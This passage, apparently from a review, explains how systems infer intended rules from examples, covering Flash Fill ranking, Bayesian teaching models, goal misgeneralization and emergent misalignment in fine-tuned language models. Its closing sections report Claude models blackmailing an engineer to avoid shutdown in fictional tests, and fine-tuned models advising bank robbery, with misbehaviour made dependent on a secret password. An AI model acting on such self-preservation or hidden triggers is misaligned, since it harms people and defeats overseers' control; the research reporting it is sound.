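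*MolmoAct* (2025) steers a single model with both drawn paths and words. After training on 100 demonstrations of picking up a clean or a dirty bowl, the model had to switch to the other bowl. Drawn paths succeeded 75% of the time, 33 percentage points more often than instructions that ten participants phrased in their own words. Their wording had to differ from the wording in training, so some of the gap again reflects unfamiliar language. Words can also specify this task completely.

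Other systems let the user combine words and pictures. *Interleave-VLA* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) accepts written commands that contain images, such as "place this into that" with a picture of each object. In simulated tests with kinds of object that were new to the robot, this raised the success rate from 21% with text alone to 53%. The system also accepted hand-drawn sketches of the objects, although it had not been trained on any. These sketches replace only the nouns, and the user still states the action in words.

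In *AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the user draws on a photograph of a room and can add a short phrase. The phrase helps because the same loop on the floor might mean "clean here" or "keep out". In a study with 32 people, task completion ranged from 85.7% to 96.4%. Among participants aged 65 or over, 92% specified a cleaning task within three attempts, compared with 48% using menus and buttons on a tablet. This is good evidence that drawing is easy to learn, but the study compared it with menus, not speech. A few robots also draw their own plan for the person to correct, as in *Action-Sketcher* (Tan, Co and colleagues, 2026).

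Photographs have become more practical too. A user of *ImageInThat* (2025) makes the goal picture by editing an image of the scene, so nobody has to arrange the objects first. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a robot model that takes a written instruction and a goal image together, and the image can show an intermediate stage as well as the end. The model in *CoT-WAM* (2026) generates its own goal image from the instruction and the current view, then uses that image to choose its actions. The user doesn't have to make a picture, but the model has to fill in every detail the instruction left open, such as where the fork goes.

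## How does a system choose one reading, and is it the one people meant?

A model that generates its own goal image has to put the fork somewhere, even if the instruction never mentioned it. Flash Fill also has to choose, because it can show only one result in each cell although millions of programs may fit what the user typed. Most systems for programming by example choose by *ranking*, which means scoring each program that fits the examples and running the one with the highest score. *FlashFill++* (Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues, 2023) defines ranking as picking "the best (or intended) program" among those consistent with the examples. However, a program can be the best by some score without being the one the user intended.

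### Scoring programs by their features

The obvious way to score programs is to rank simpler ones higher. An early ranking for Flash Fill did this with hand-written rules. It gave a higher rank to programs that assembled the output from fewer pieces, and to programs that located positions by the surrounding text rather than by counting characters. Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, give three cases from Excel users that show why simplicity is not enough.

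| The user's one example | A wrong program that fits it | What it does to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Roger → Mr. Roger | Takes the "r" in "Mr." from the first letter of the name, in lower case | Simon → Ms. Simon |
| Mark Sipser → M.Sipser | Starts every output with a fixed "M" | Louis Johnson → M.Johnson |
| 243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145 → Cambridge | Takes the third word made of letters | 512 Wir Ave,Los Angeles, CA 78911 → Los |

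In the first two cases, the single letter "r" should be fixed text but the single letter "M" should come from the name, so no general preference about single letters gets both right. Other clues can distinguish them. The "r" stands between two characters that the program has to supply, because "Roger" contains neither a capital M nor a full stop. The "M" of "M.Sipser" is the capital letter at the start of the input, and people often want the first capital of a name.

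Singh and Gulwani turn clues like these into numbers, called *features*, and add them up with weights:

$$f = w_0 + w_1g_1 + w_2g_2 + \dots + w_mg_m.$$

Each $g$ is a feature, such as the length of a copied piece, whether its case changes, or how often a pattern occurs. The weights come from training on tasks with several examples each. A program that fits all the examples of a task counts as correct, and one that fits a single example but fails on another counts as incorrect, so nobody has to label programs by hand. Training adjusts the weights so that, on as many examples as possible, some correct program scores higher than every incorrect one. It doesn't matter which correct program scores highest, because any of them will fill the column properly.

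More than ten million programs fit the "Mr. Roger" example alone, too many to score one at a time, so Singh and Gulwani score the parts of programs separately. They then search the graph of parts for the best route, much as navigation software searches for the shortest road.

They tested the method on 175 tasks from help forums and the Excel product team, using some for training and the rest for testing. The average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 with the hand-written ranking to 1.48 with the learned one. In one test on 123 tasks, the learned ranking solved 91 (74%) from a single example, and the hand-written ranking solved none.

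The improvement may be larger than those averages suggest. Each task came with only five examples, and on 72 of the 123 tasks the hand-written ranking used all five, so its true average could be well above 4.17. But the same limit makes success easier, because a program passed if it reproduced five known outputs, and some that passed might have failed on a sixth.

### What a ranking takes for granted

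A learned ranking relies on new users wanting the same kind of thing as earlier users. This seems to hold quite well for spreadsheets. When Singh and Gulwani trained on only a fifth of their tasks, their system still needed an average of 1.52 examples per task, and doubling the training set lowered this only to 1.44.

The ranking gives the wrong result for people who want something unusual. Suppose someone types "M.Sipser", meaning the M to stand for "member". The ranking will produce "L.Johnson" in the next row, as most people would have wanted, because the score can't distinguish this user from the others. The user can correct the mistake with a second example, provided they notice it.

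FlashFill++ applies its designers' preferences more rigidly than a weighted sum does. The designers put the operations in an order of precedence, and the system tries a lower operation only if the higher ones have produced no program. This keeps the search manageable in a language of more than 40 operations. It also means that a program using a preferred operation wins even if several weaker clues count against it, whereas in a weighted sum those clues can together outweigh the preference.

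Cambronero and colleagues mention systems without date operations that, given the example "nov" → "November", turn "jan" into "Janember". No ranking of programs could prevent this, because the right program can't be written in the systems' language.

### When the choice of examples is itself evidence

All of these rankings use the examples only to eliminate programs. Examples can tell a system more if it also considers how the person came to pick them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, separates the two questions:

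$$P(\text{rule}\mid\text{examples}) \;\propto\; P(\text{examples}\mid\text{rule})\times P(\text{rule}).$$

The last term, the *prior*, is how plausible the rule was before any examples. A ranking score serves roughly the same purpose. The term before it, the *likelihood*, is the probability that someone with this rule in mind would give exactly these examples.

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, applied the formula to a guessing game. A hidden rule accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few of the accepted numbers and has to judge which others the rule would accept. If the examples are random draws from the accepted numbers, and the rule accepts $|h|$ of them, each draw has probability $1/|h|$, so $n$ particular draws have probability

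$$P(\text{examples}\mid\text{rule}) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}.$$

Suppose the examples are 10, 20 and 30. There are 10 multiples of 10 up to 100, and 50 even numbers. Three draws therefore favour "multiples of 10" over "even numbers" by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{50}{10}\right)^3 = 125.$$

Both rules fit the three draws, but if the rule were "even numbers", it would be a remarkable coincidence that all three ended in zero. The table shows how quickly this kind of evidence accumulates for a player who at first considers four rules equally plausible.

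| Rule | Numbers it accepts | Probability after 10 | Probability after 10, 20, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 10 | 56% | 88% |
| Multiples of 5 | 20 | 28% | 11% |
| Even numbers | 50 | 11% | 0.7% |
| Any number | 100 | 6% | 0.1% |

A version space would contain all four rules after the third example, just as it did after the first.

A bias is still needed alongside the likelihood. The rule "10, 20 or 30 and nothing else" accepts only three numbers, so its likelihood is $(10/3)^3$, or about 37, times that of "multiples of 10". Only the prior can offset this advantage. Tenenbaum excluded such rules from the start. The 5,083 rules in his model are all either ordinary mathematical properties, such as squares and multiples, or unbroken runs of numbers, such as 16 to 23.

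Tenenbaum compared the model with the judgements of eight people. When they saw only the number 60, they rated most other numbers about equally likely to belong with it, with 50 a little ahead of 51. When they saw 60, 80, 10 and 30, they accepted multiples of 10 and rejected almost everything else, though "multiples of 5" also fitted. The examples 60, 52, 57 and 55 satisfy no simple mathematical rule, and people accepted numbers near them. Their confidence fell below 50% two or three numbers beyond the examples. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version based only on whether each rule fitted the examples accounted for 74%, and a version that always used the smallest fitting rule accounted for 47%. Eight people are very few, and the model had two adjustable settings, but the gap between 91% and 74% suggests that people treat examples as a sample and notice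 coincidences in it.

It is less clear that this helps Flash Fill. Spreadsheet users usually start at the top of the column and type the output for whatever is there, rather than drawing rows at random from a rule. Given those inputs, every program in the version space produces the typed outputs with certainty, so the likelihood is the same for all of them and the choice between them depends only on the prior. The choice of rows is evidence of the user's goal only if the goal influenced it, as when people choose examples to teach.

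### Examples that people choose in order to teach

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, contrast two sets of examples for "even numbers". As random draws, 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally probable. As lessons they are very different, since a beginner who saw the first set would probably conclude that the rule was "the number 2". In the model that Ho and colleagues use, a teacher picks examples $d$ for a rule $h$ with a probability that depends on what a learner would make of them:

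$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h) \;\propto\; P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)^{\alpha}.$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how carefully the teacher chooses examples. At 0 the teacher ignores how helpful each example is, and as $\alpha$ grows the teacher increasingly chooses the most helpful ones.

A learner who expects such a teacher can draw stronger conclusions. Suppose a person has in mind either "multiples of 10" or "even numbers" and can name only one number, 20 or 14. Someone who means multiples of 10 has to say 20. Both numbers are even, but 14 is the more helpful example of "even numbers" because it rules out "multiples of 10". If the learner considered both rules equally likely beforehand, how likely should it consider "multiples of 10" after hearing "20"?

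| What the learner assumes | How often someone who means "even" says 20 | Probability of "multiples of 10" after hearing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The person picks at random | 1 in 2 | 67% |
| The person teaches, with $\alpha = 1$ | 1 in 4 | 80% |
| The person teaches, with $\alpha = 2$ | 1 in 10 | 91% |

People behave differently when they mean to teach. In one experiment by Ho and colleagues, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three goals. About half only had to reach the goal, while the others had to show a partner where it was. One goal could be reached equally quickly by going right and then up or by going up and then right. Going up first was clearer, because more of the moves on the other route also suited a different goal in the lower right corner. In the six rounds where the route could make a difference, people who were showing a partner the goal took the clearer route 3.6 times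 on average, compared with 2.1 times for those who only had to reach it.

In a second experiment, the grid had coloured tiles, some of them dangerous, and the demonstrator knew which colours were safe. People who were only doing the task took an efficient path to the end, while people who were showing it took detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and sometimes went back and forth where two safe colours met. A robot that recognised the detours as teaching would learn which tiles it could cross in a different grid, but one that took them for part of the task would waste a lot of time repeating them.

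*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu and colleagues, 2020) applies the same reasoning to input-output examples. In linguistics, *pragmatic* inference means working out what a speaker means from their choice of these words over others. The paper's system scores a program on whether it fits the examples and on whether a sensible user would have picked those examples to convey it. In a user study with simple patterns on a grid, people conveyed their intended programs more effectively to this system than to one that checked only the fit.

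All this assumes that the person is trying to teach. Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out that communicative demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something. A system often cannot tell whether it and its user share that understanding. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan therefore asked, in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), whether it is safer to mistake a teacher for someone merely doing the task, or the reverse. They proved that the literal interpretation, which treats the person as merely doing the task, is more robust, and their experiments with human data supported this.

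This is because a teacher who picks examples for a literal learner helps that learner even if the learner doesn't know anyone is teaching, whereas a learner who expects a teacher reads meaning into accidental choices. In the table above, someone who means "even numbers" and picks at random will say 20 half the time, and a learner who assumes $\alpha = 2$ will then be 91% sure of the wrong rule. The results of the coloured-tile experiment fit this explanation. Ho and colleagues gave the recorded paths to a standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. It still learned the rewards better from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it.

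For a tool like Flash Fill, the literal assumption looks right most of the time, since a user who fills in the top two rows probably hasn't thought about which rows would be most informative. It fits less well when a system has asked for an informative example.

### A language model as the judge

Language models bring another kind of prior. Their training on huge amounts of text gives them expectations about names, dates and addresses that no designer of a ranking could write down. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, use these expectations to choose among programs:

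1. A language model writes a batch of Python programs, 32 in most of the tests, from a single example.
2. The system discards those that don't fit the example and runs the rest on the rows still waiting for an output.
3. It picks a row on which the programs disagree and gives a language model, usually a stronger one, the list of candidate outputs. The model says which looks most plausible.
4. The system drops every program that gives a different output for that row, and repeats the process until the remaining programs agree on all the rows.

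In one task, the example turns "ILP 2009, Leuven, Belgium, July 02-04, 2009" into "Belgium". For a later row, "ILP 2007, Corvallis, OR, USA, June 19-21, 2007", some programs that fit this example return "OR" and others return "USA". The model chose "USA", a choice that depends on the fact that Belgium is a country and Oregon is not. A ranking based on the length and position of text cannot use that fact.

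Lee and colleagues tried this on 119 text-editing tasks for which the batch contained both right and wrong programs. A randomly chosen program that fitted the example filled in all four remaining rows correctly on 66.6% of the tasks. This rose to 93.3% with the language model as judge. Success was easier on these tasks because the batch always contained a correct program. On the full set of tasks, the method raised accuracy from 72.7% to 82.5%, and from 80.0% to 90.2% when they used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, for both jobs.

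The method fails when the text has no meaning for the model to use. In one task, the example turns "worCiqshrbrgrplzaaBirqvwic" into "wor". The program could be taking the first three characters, or everything up to the first capital letter. The next row, "htvpAsgrwbsoeigjvtryhtfp", gives "htv" under the first rule and "htvp" under the second. The model chose "htv", but the intended answer was "htvp". The old hand-written ranking for Flash Fill favoured rules that describe positions by the surrounding text, so it would have leaned towards the capital letter. It would have been right only by luck, because nothing in the example favours either rule. Lee and colleagues say it would be better to ask the user.

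A written description does not always prevent such failures. Another task asked for a function that checks whether a text contains an "a" followed by two or three "b"s. The text "abbbba" contains an "a" followed by three "b"s and then a fourth. The task's author counted it as a match, but the model classified it as a non-match.

### Do models find the rule the designer had in mind?

These tests count a program as correct if its outputs are correct, so they don't show whether the system found the intended rule. Finding out requires examining the rule itself, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* for a set of puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The 480 tasks cover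 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, asking each model to produce the grid and state its rule. The models did every task once as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for each colour, and once as images. The researchers took the human answers from an earlier study, in which people saw images and also wrote down their rules.

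The team then sorted the rules by hand. A rule was *correct-intended* if it captured the concept the designer intended, *correct-unintended* if it worked on all the example pairs without capturing that concept, and *incorrect* if it failed on the example pairs. One member classified each rule, a second reviewed the classification, and the group discussed doubtful cases. When four members independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed on an average of 84.8% of them.

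In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude found this rule, but Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. Gemini's rule worked on every example pair but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The colour numbers are arbitrary labels, so a person looking at the picture could not have considered this rule.

The next table covers only the tasks each solver got right and shows what kind of rule accompanied the correct grid. The models could also run Python code.

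| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, images | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini, and 19% of Claude's, came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because almost a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to judge. Excluding them raises the figure to 8.9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, which is very unlikely, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

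Unintended rules often escape notice because they often produce the right answer. Going by the percentages that Beger and colleagues report, o3 gave an unintended rule about 137 times on the text tasks, and the resulting grid was right in about 76 of those cases. In one case, Claude's rule for finding the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes was to pick the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This makes some sense, since other shapes cover part of the bottom one, and it gave the right grid. But the rule would fail if the bottom shape were a solid block with a thin cross on top.

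### The reversal with images

When the same tasks were given as images, the models produced far fewer correct grids, but they stated the intended rule more often than they applied it correctly. This table covers all 480 tasks, including those where the grid was wrong. The rule figures for text are again calculated from the reported percentages.

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
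|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Grading only the grids overstates how well o3 and Gemini found the intended rule in text tasks and understates it in image tasks. Claude is an exception on text tasks, where it stated the intended rule slightly more often than it solved the task.

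The models had trouble with images largely because they misread them. The researchers saw signs of this in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's, such as getting the size of the grid wrong, placing an object slightly off or confusing two colours. When o3 could run Python, its score on images rose from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it could then use image-processing software to read the grid.

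The rule a model states is only indirect evidence of how it reached its answer. In more than 90% of the cases the team checked, the rule matched the model's grid, whether or not the grid was correct, but a model could still produce a grid by one method and describe another. A model's reading of a puzzle can also change between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the text tasks three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times on only about 55% of them.

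### How far the comparison with people goes

People and models did not face the same task, since the models' best results came from digits and the people saw colours. A person working from a table of digits might also notice that the largest number always wins. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that earlier claims about human-like reasoning in models rested on scores from this same digit format, so it is fair to ask how the models achieved those scores.

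The earlier study also kept people's stated rules only when their grid was correct. People solved 73% of the tasks and stated the intended rule on at least 54% of them, but the true figure could be much higher. The data therefore can't show whether people find the intended rule more often than o3, which found it on 57% of tasks, only that people's correct answers are more often based on it than o3's are.

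All three models date from 2025, and the researchers did not run them at their highest reasoning settings. A small test suggests that a later model, GPT-5.2, still relied on digits. Beger and colleagues took two sets of harder puzzles from the same family and replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0. In two runs on the first set, accuracy fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. On the second set, it fell from 23% to 17% and from 23% to 13%. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so the model had depended on something about the digits. That could be numerical shortcuts of the kind Gemini used, or just familiarity with a format common in training data.

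The intended reading of a puzzle is the one its designer had in mind, and other people don't always see it. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 puzzles of the same type to 260 people. With up to three attempts at each puzzle, a supervised group of 40 averaged about 90% correct and an online group of 220 averaged about 80%. People who got a puzzle wrong often submitted the same wrong grid as others. On one puzzle, which required completing a rotating pattern, 54 people in the online group drew the right answer at the first attempt, but a larger number drew one of the same three wrong answers.

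## What goes wrong when examples are used to train a model's goals?

Flash Fill and language models can work out a rule from examples they are given without the software changing, but training changes the model itself. A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs resemble those in the examples or its actions earn more reward. These adjustments can affect its behaviour in any situation, including those that none of the examples covered.

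SMARTedit stored every rule that still fitted the user's demonstration, so its designers could look them up. A trained network keeps no such record, so nobody can list the rules it might have learned. People usually find out what it has learned by putting it in a new situation and seeing what it does.

### When more information makes a driver worse

The most direct way to train on demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, in which a network receives what the demonstrator saw and learns to predict what the demonstrator did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical case of how this can fail. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees only the road, and the other also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the one without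 the dashboard drives well.

The other network has learned to brake when the light is on. That works on the recordings because a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking the next. But when the network is driving, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts braking. This is *causal confusion*, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies the demonstrator's action for the cause of that action.

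De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five standard tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. They trained some networks with access to the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen, and others without it. The networks without it approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while the others needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action was better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing.

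They also cite another team's results from simulated driving, where some networks could see the car's recent path and others could not.

| Measure | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A developer who checked only the first row would have chosen the worse driver.

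The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose again uses a list of candidates. If the network observes $n$ separate things, each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are $2^n$ candidates, or 1,024 for ten things. They train one network that can act on any candidate by ignoring the rest of its input. Then they either ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidates disagree most, or let the candidates act and see which earn the most reward. The situations they ask the expert about are distinguishing inputs. Querying the expert this way took far fewer questions than DAgger, an established method that also queries the expert.

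*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the results come from simplified settings in which the researchers had added the misleading signal themselves. A camera image isn't already divided into a short list of features. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where the human was looking, which the recorded actions don't include, to steer the network away from irrelevant parts of the image.

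### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these problems persist even when the designer states the goal outright, as a reward. Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. Collecting the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

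The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent avoided obstacles as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but it could influence the agent only in the training levels, where getting the coin and moving right always earned the same points.

Goal misgeneralisation is different from ordinary incompetence, such as falling into a pit. Langosco and colleagues define it by two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like the behaviour of a system without one. For a path $\tau$ through the environment, the second condition is

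$$\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \;>\; \sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left side is the probability of the path averaged over agents with many different rewards $R$, and the right side is the same average over policies $d$ that nobody optimised for anything. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or policy is beforehand, so the conclusion depends partly on the observer's assumptions.

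The reward alone can be misleading, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin on the way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 different levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, not a partial grasp of the goal.

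A hundred thousand levels didn't help because the coin was at the end of every one, just as ten more place settings on the near side of the table would not distinguish the diner's left from the window side. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

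Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show that an agent can learn one goal even when its training fits several. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not favoured colour over shape, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. In a different maze, the agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned nothing. Langosco and colleagues expect such substitute goals to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because they rely on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback.

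### From bad car advice to bank robbery

In the games, the wrong goal was about as narrow as the right one, but language models can generalize much more broadly from their examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained, or *fine-tuned*, GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The second result suggests that the flawed code alone did not cause the effect, and that the assistant's apparent reason for writing it mattered.

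*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one kind of answer, then asked it 44 other questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

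Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the other wrong answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, even though the models received a score for each answer rather than text to imitate.

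Reported rates vary widely:

| Reported by | Fine-tuned models | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, citing Turner and others | A model with 14 billion parameters | 40%, with 99% of answers coherent |
| *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* | OLMo 3 7B on wrong car, career or education advice | Over 40% |
| *Activation Oracles* | Six small models on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat | 18% in one model, negligible in five |

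The measures of misalignment differ too much for an exact comparison. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) counts answers as misaligned if they score below 3 on a scale from 0 to 9, while *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses 56 questions and counts answers that a GPT-4o judge scores below 30. Misalignment was broad but uneven in the OLMo model, where questions about safety and harm generally produced the most misaligned answers and questions about everyday relationships produced fewer.

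*Activation Oracles* (2025) attributes its low rates to the ordinary chat in the training data, which is what one would expect from CoinRun. Six thousand pieces of bad car advice fit "give bad advice about cars" and "give harmful advice" equally well. Ordinary chat adds good answers to other kinds of questions, which fit only the first goal.

Correct answers from the same field also help, but the amount needed varies by field. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only once 75% were wrong.

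### Why does the model take the broad reading?

One explanation is that the model adopts a character. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits this activity into many features that people can try to interpret. One feature that became more active normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. When the researchers amplified it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they suppressed it in the fine-tuned models, their answers improved. The researchers suggest that a language model learns many characters from the text it first trains on. Strengthening a bad character is an easy way to make wrong car advice more probable, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more probable.

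Another explanation is forgetting. AI companies train their models to behave safely before releasing them, and fine-tuning may weaken the effect of that training, so that earlier behavior returns. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, though to a lesser extent. Forgetting explains this result more easily, because it is hard to see what bad character a model would pick up from popular chemistry answers.

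Forgetting safety training can't be the whole explanation either. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it had little safety training to forget. It scored 7% on their misalignment test before the experiment, because of a few narrow problems, and training on the wrong advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

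A more general possibility is that the broad rule is easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others, who found that training produces a generally misaligned model more efficiently than a narrowly misaligned one, and that the general model is more stable. Zhang and colleagues tried various training schedules, but found none that taught risky financial advice equally well while causing noticeably less misalignment elsewhere. This possibility doesn't rule out the other explanations, since a ready-made bad character could make the broad rule easier to learn.

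The outcome also depends on what the model was like beforehand. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

### Giving the examples a different reason

If training on insecure code does no broad damage when the examples ask for it as a lesson, developers can add similar requests deliberately. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "write insecure code", and leaves it out when people use the model. Two papers with the same main title introduced the method in October 2025. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan and others, describes it as a change that "explains away the apparent intent of the data". Because the examples now show the model following an instruction,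 training on them is less likely to make it malicious.

The other *Inoculation Prompting* paper (2025) sketches a mathematical model. Let $T(C)$ be how often a model shows a trait in context $C$, where $C_0$ is normal use and $C_s$ includes the instruction. Suppose that training raises the trait in the instructed context to the level $T^*$ shown in the examples, and that a fraction $k$ of this change carries over to normal use. The trait's level in normal use then becomes

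$$T(C_0) + k\,\big(T^* - T(C_s)\big).$$

Suppose a model never cheats on coding tests in normal use, cheats 90% of the time when told to, and then trains on examples that always cheat. Training without the instruction raises its cheating in normal use from 0% to 100%. Training with the instruction raises cheating under that instruction by only 10 percentage points, and if $k$, the share of the change that carries over to normal use, is 0.5, cheating in normal use rises by 5 points. By this reasoning, an instruction works better if it draws out more of the bad behaviour before training, and the paper reports that pattern. But a small $k$ also limits how much of the wanted behaviour carries over, so the researchers keep their instructions simple.

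Two papers try to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait while it still learns the wanted ones. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction used in inoculation prompting with a small addition to the model's weights. The basic version strongly suppresses the unwanted trait but retains less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marks risky advice with an invented word. When the advice was in German or Shakespearean English, the model picked up the style outside the marked examples, while the marker reduced the misalignment there. Inoculation prompting still worked better overall than the invented word.

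Inoculation narrows the rule but doesn't remove it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) improves the results by adding a small set of examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. Its models still misbehave when explicitly asked to, although the researchers could make most of this misbehaviour depend on a secret password.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

Inoculation gives bad examples a harmless explanation, and developers can also give good examples a better explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models worked as agents with a goal they could achieve unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down.

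| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which it advises users on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

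The drop from 15% to 3% is the clearest evidence that reasons matter, because the assistant faced the same kind of scenario and behaved well in both training sets. The result in the last row is more surprising, since the training contained only conversations and the assistant never faced the dilemma itself. But those conversations differed in their answers as well as their reasoning, because Claude had rewritten every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step the rate was 19%, so the gain depended on both careful answers and the choice of subject.

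Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, where the advice data gave the best overall result. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios. It almost stopped blackmailing people, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

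Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault arose because Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat. When the model was placed in a dramatic story where it could use tools, it relied on what it had learned about AI systems from earlier training text. It behaved worse when the story gave it a name other than Claude, as if the safety training had taught it how Claude behaves in conversation rather than how to behave in general.

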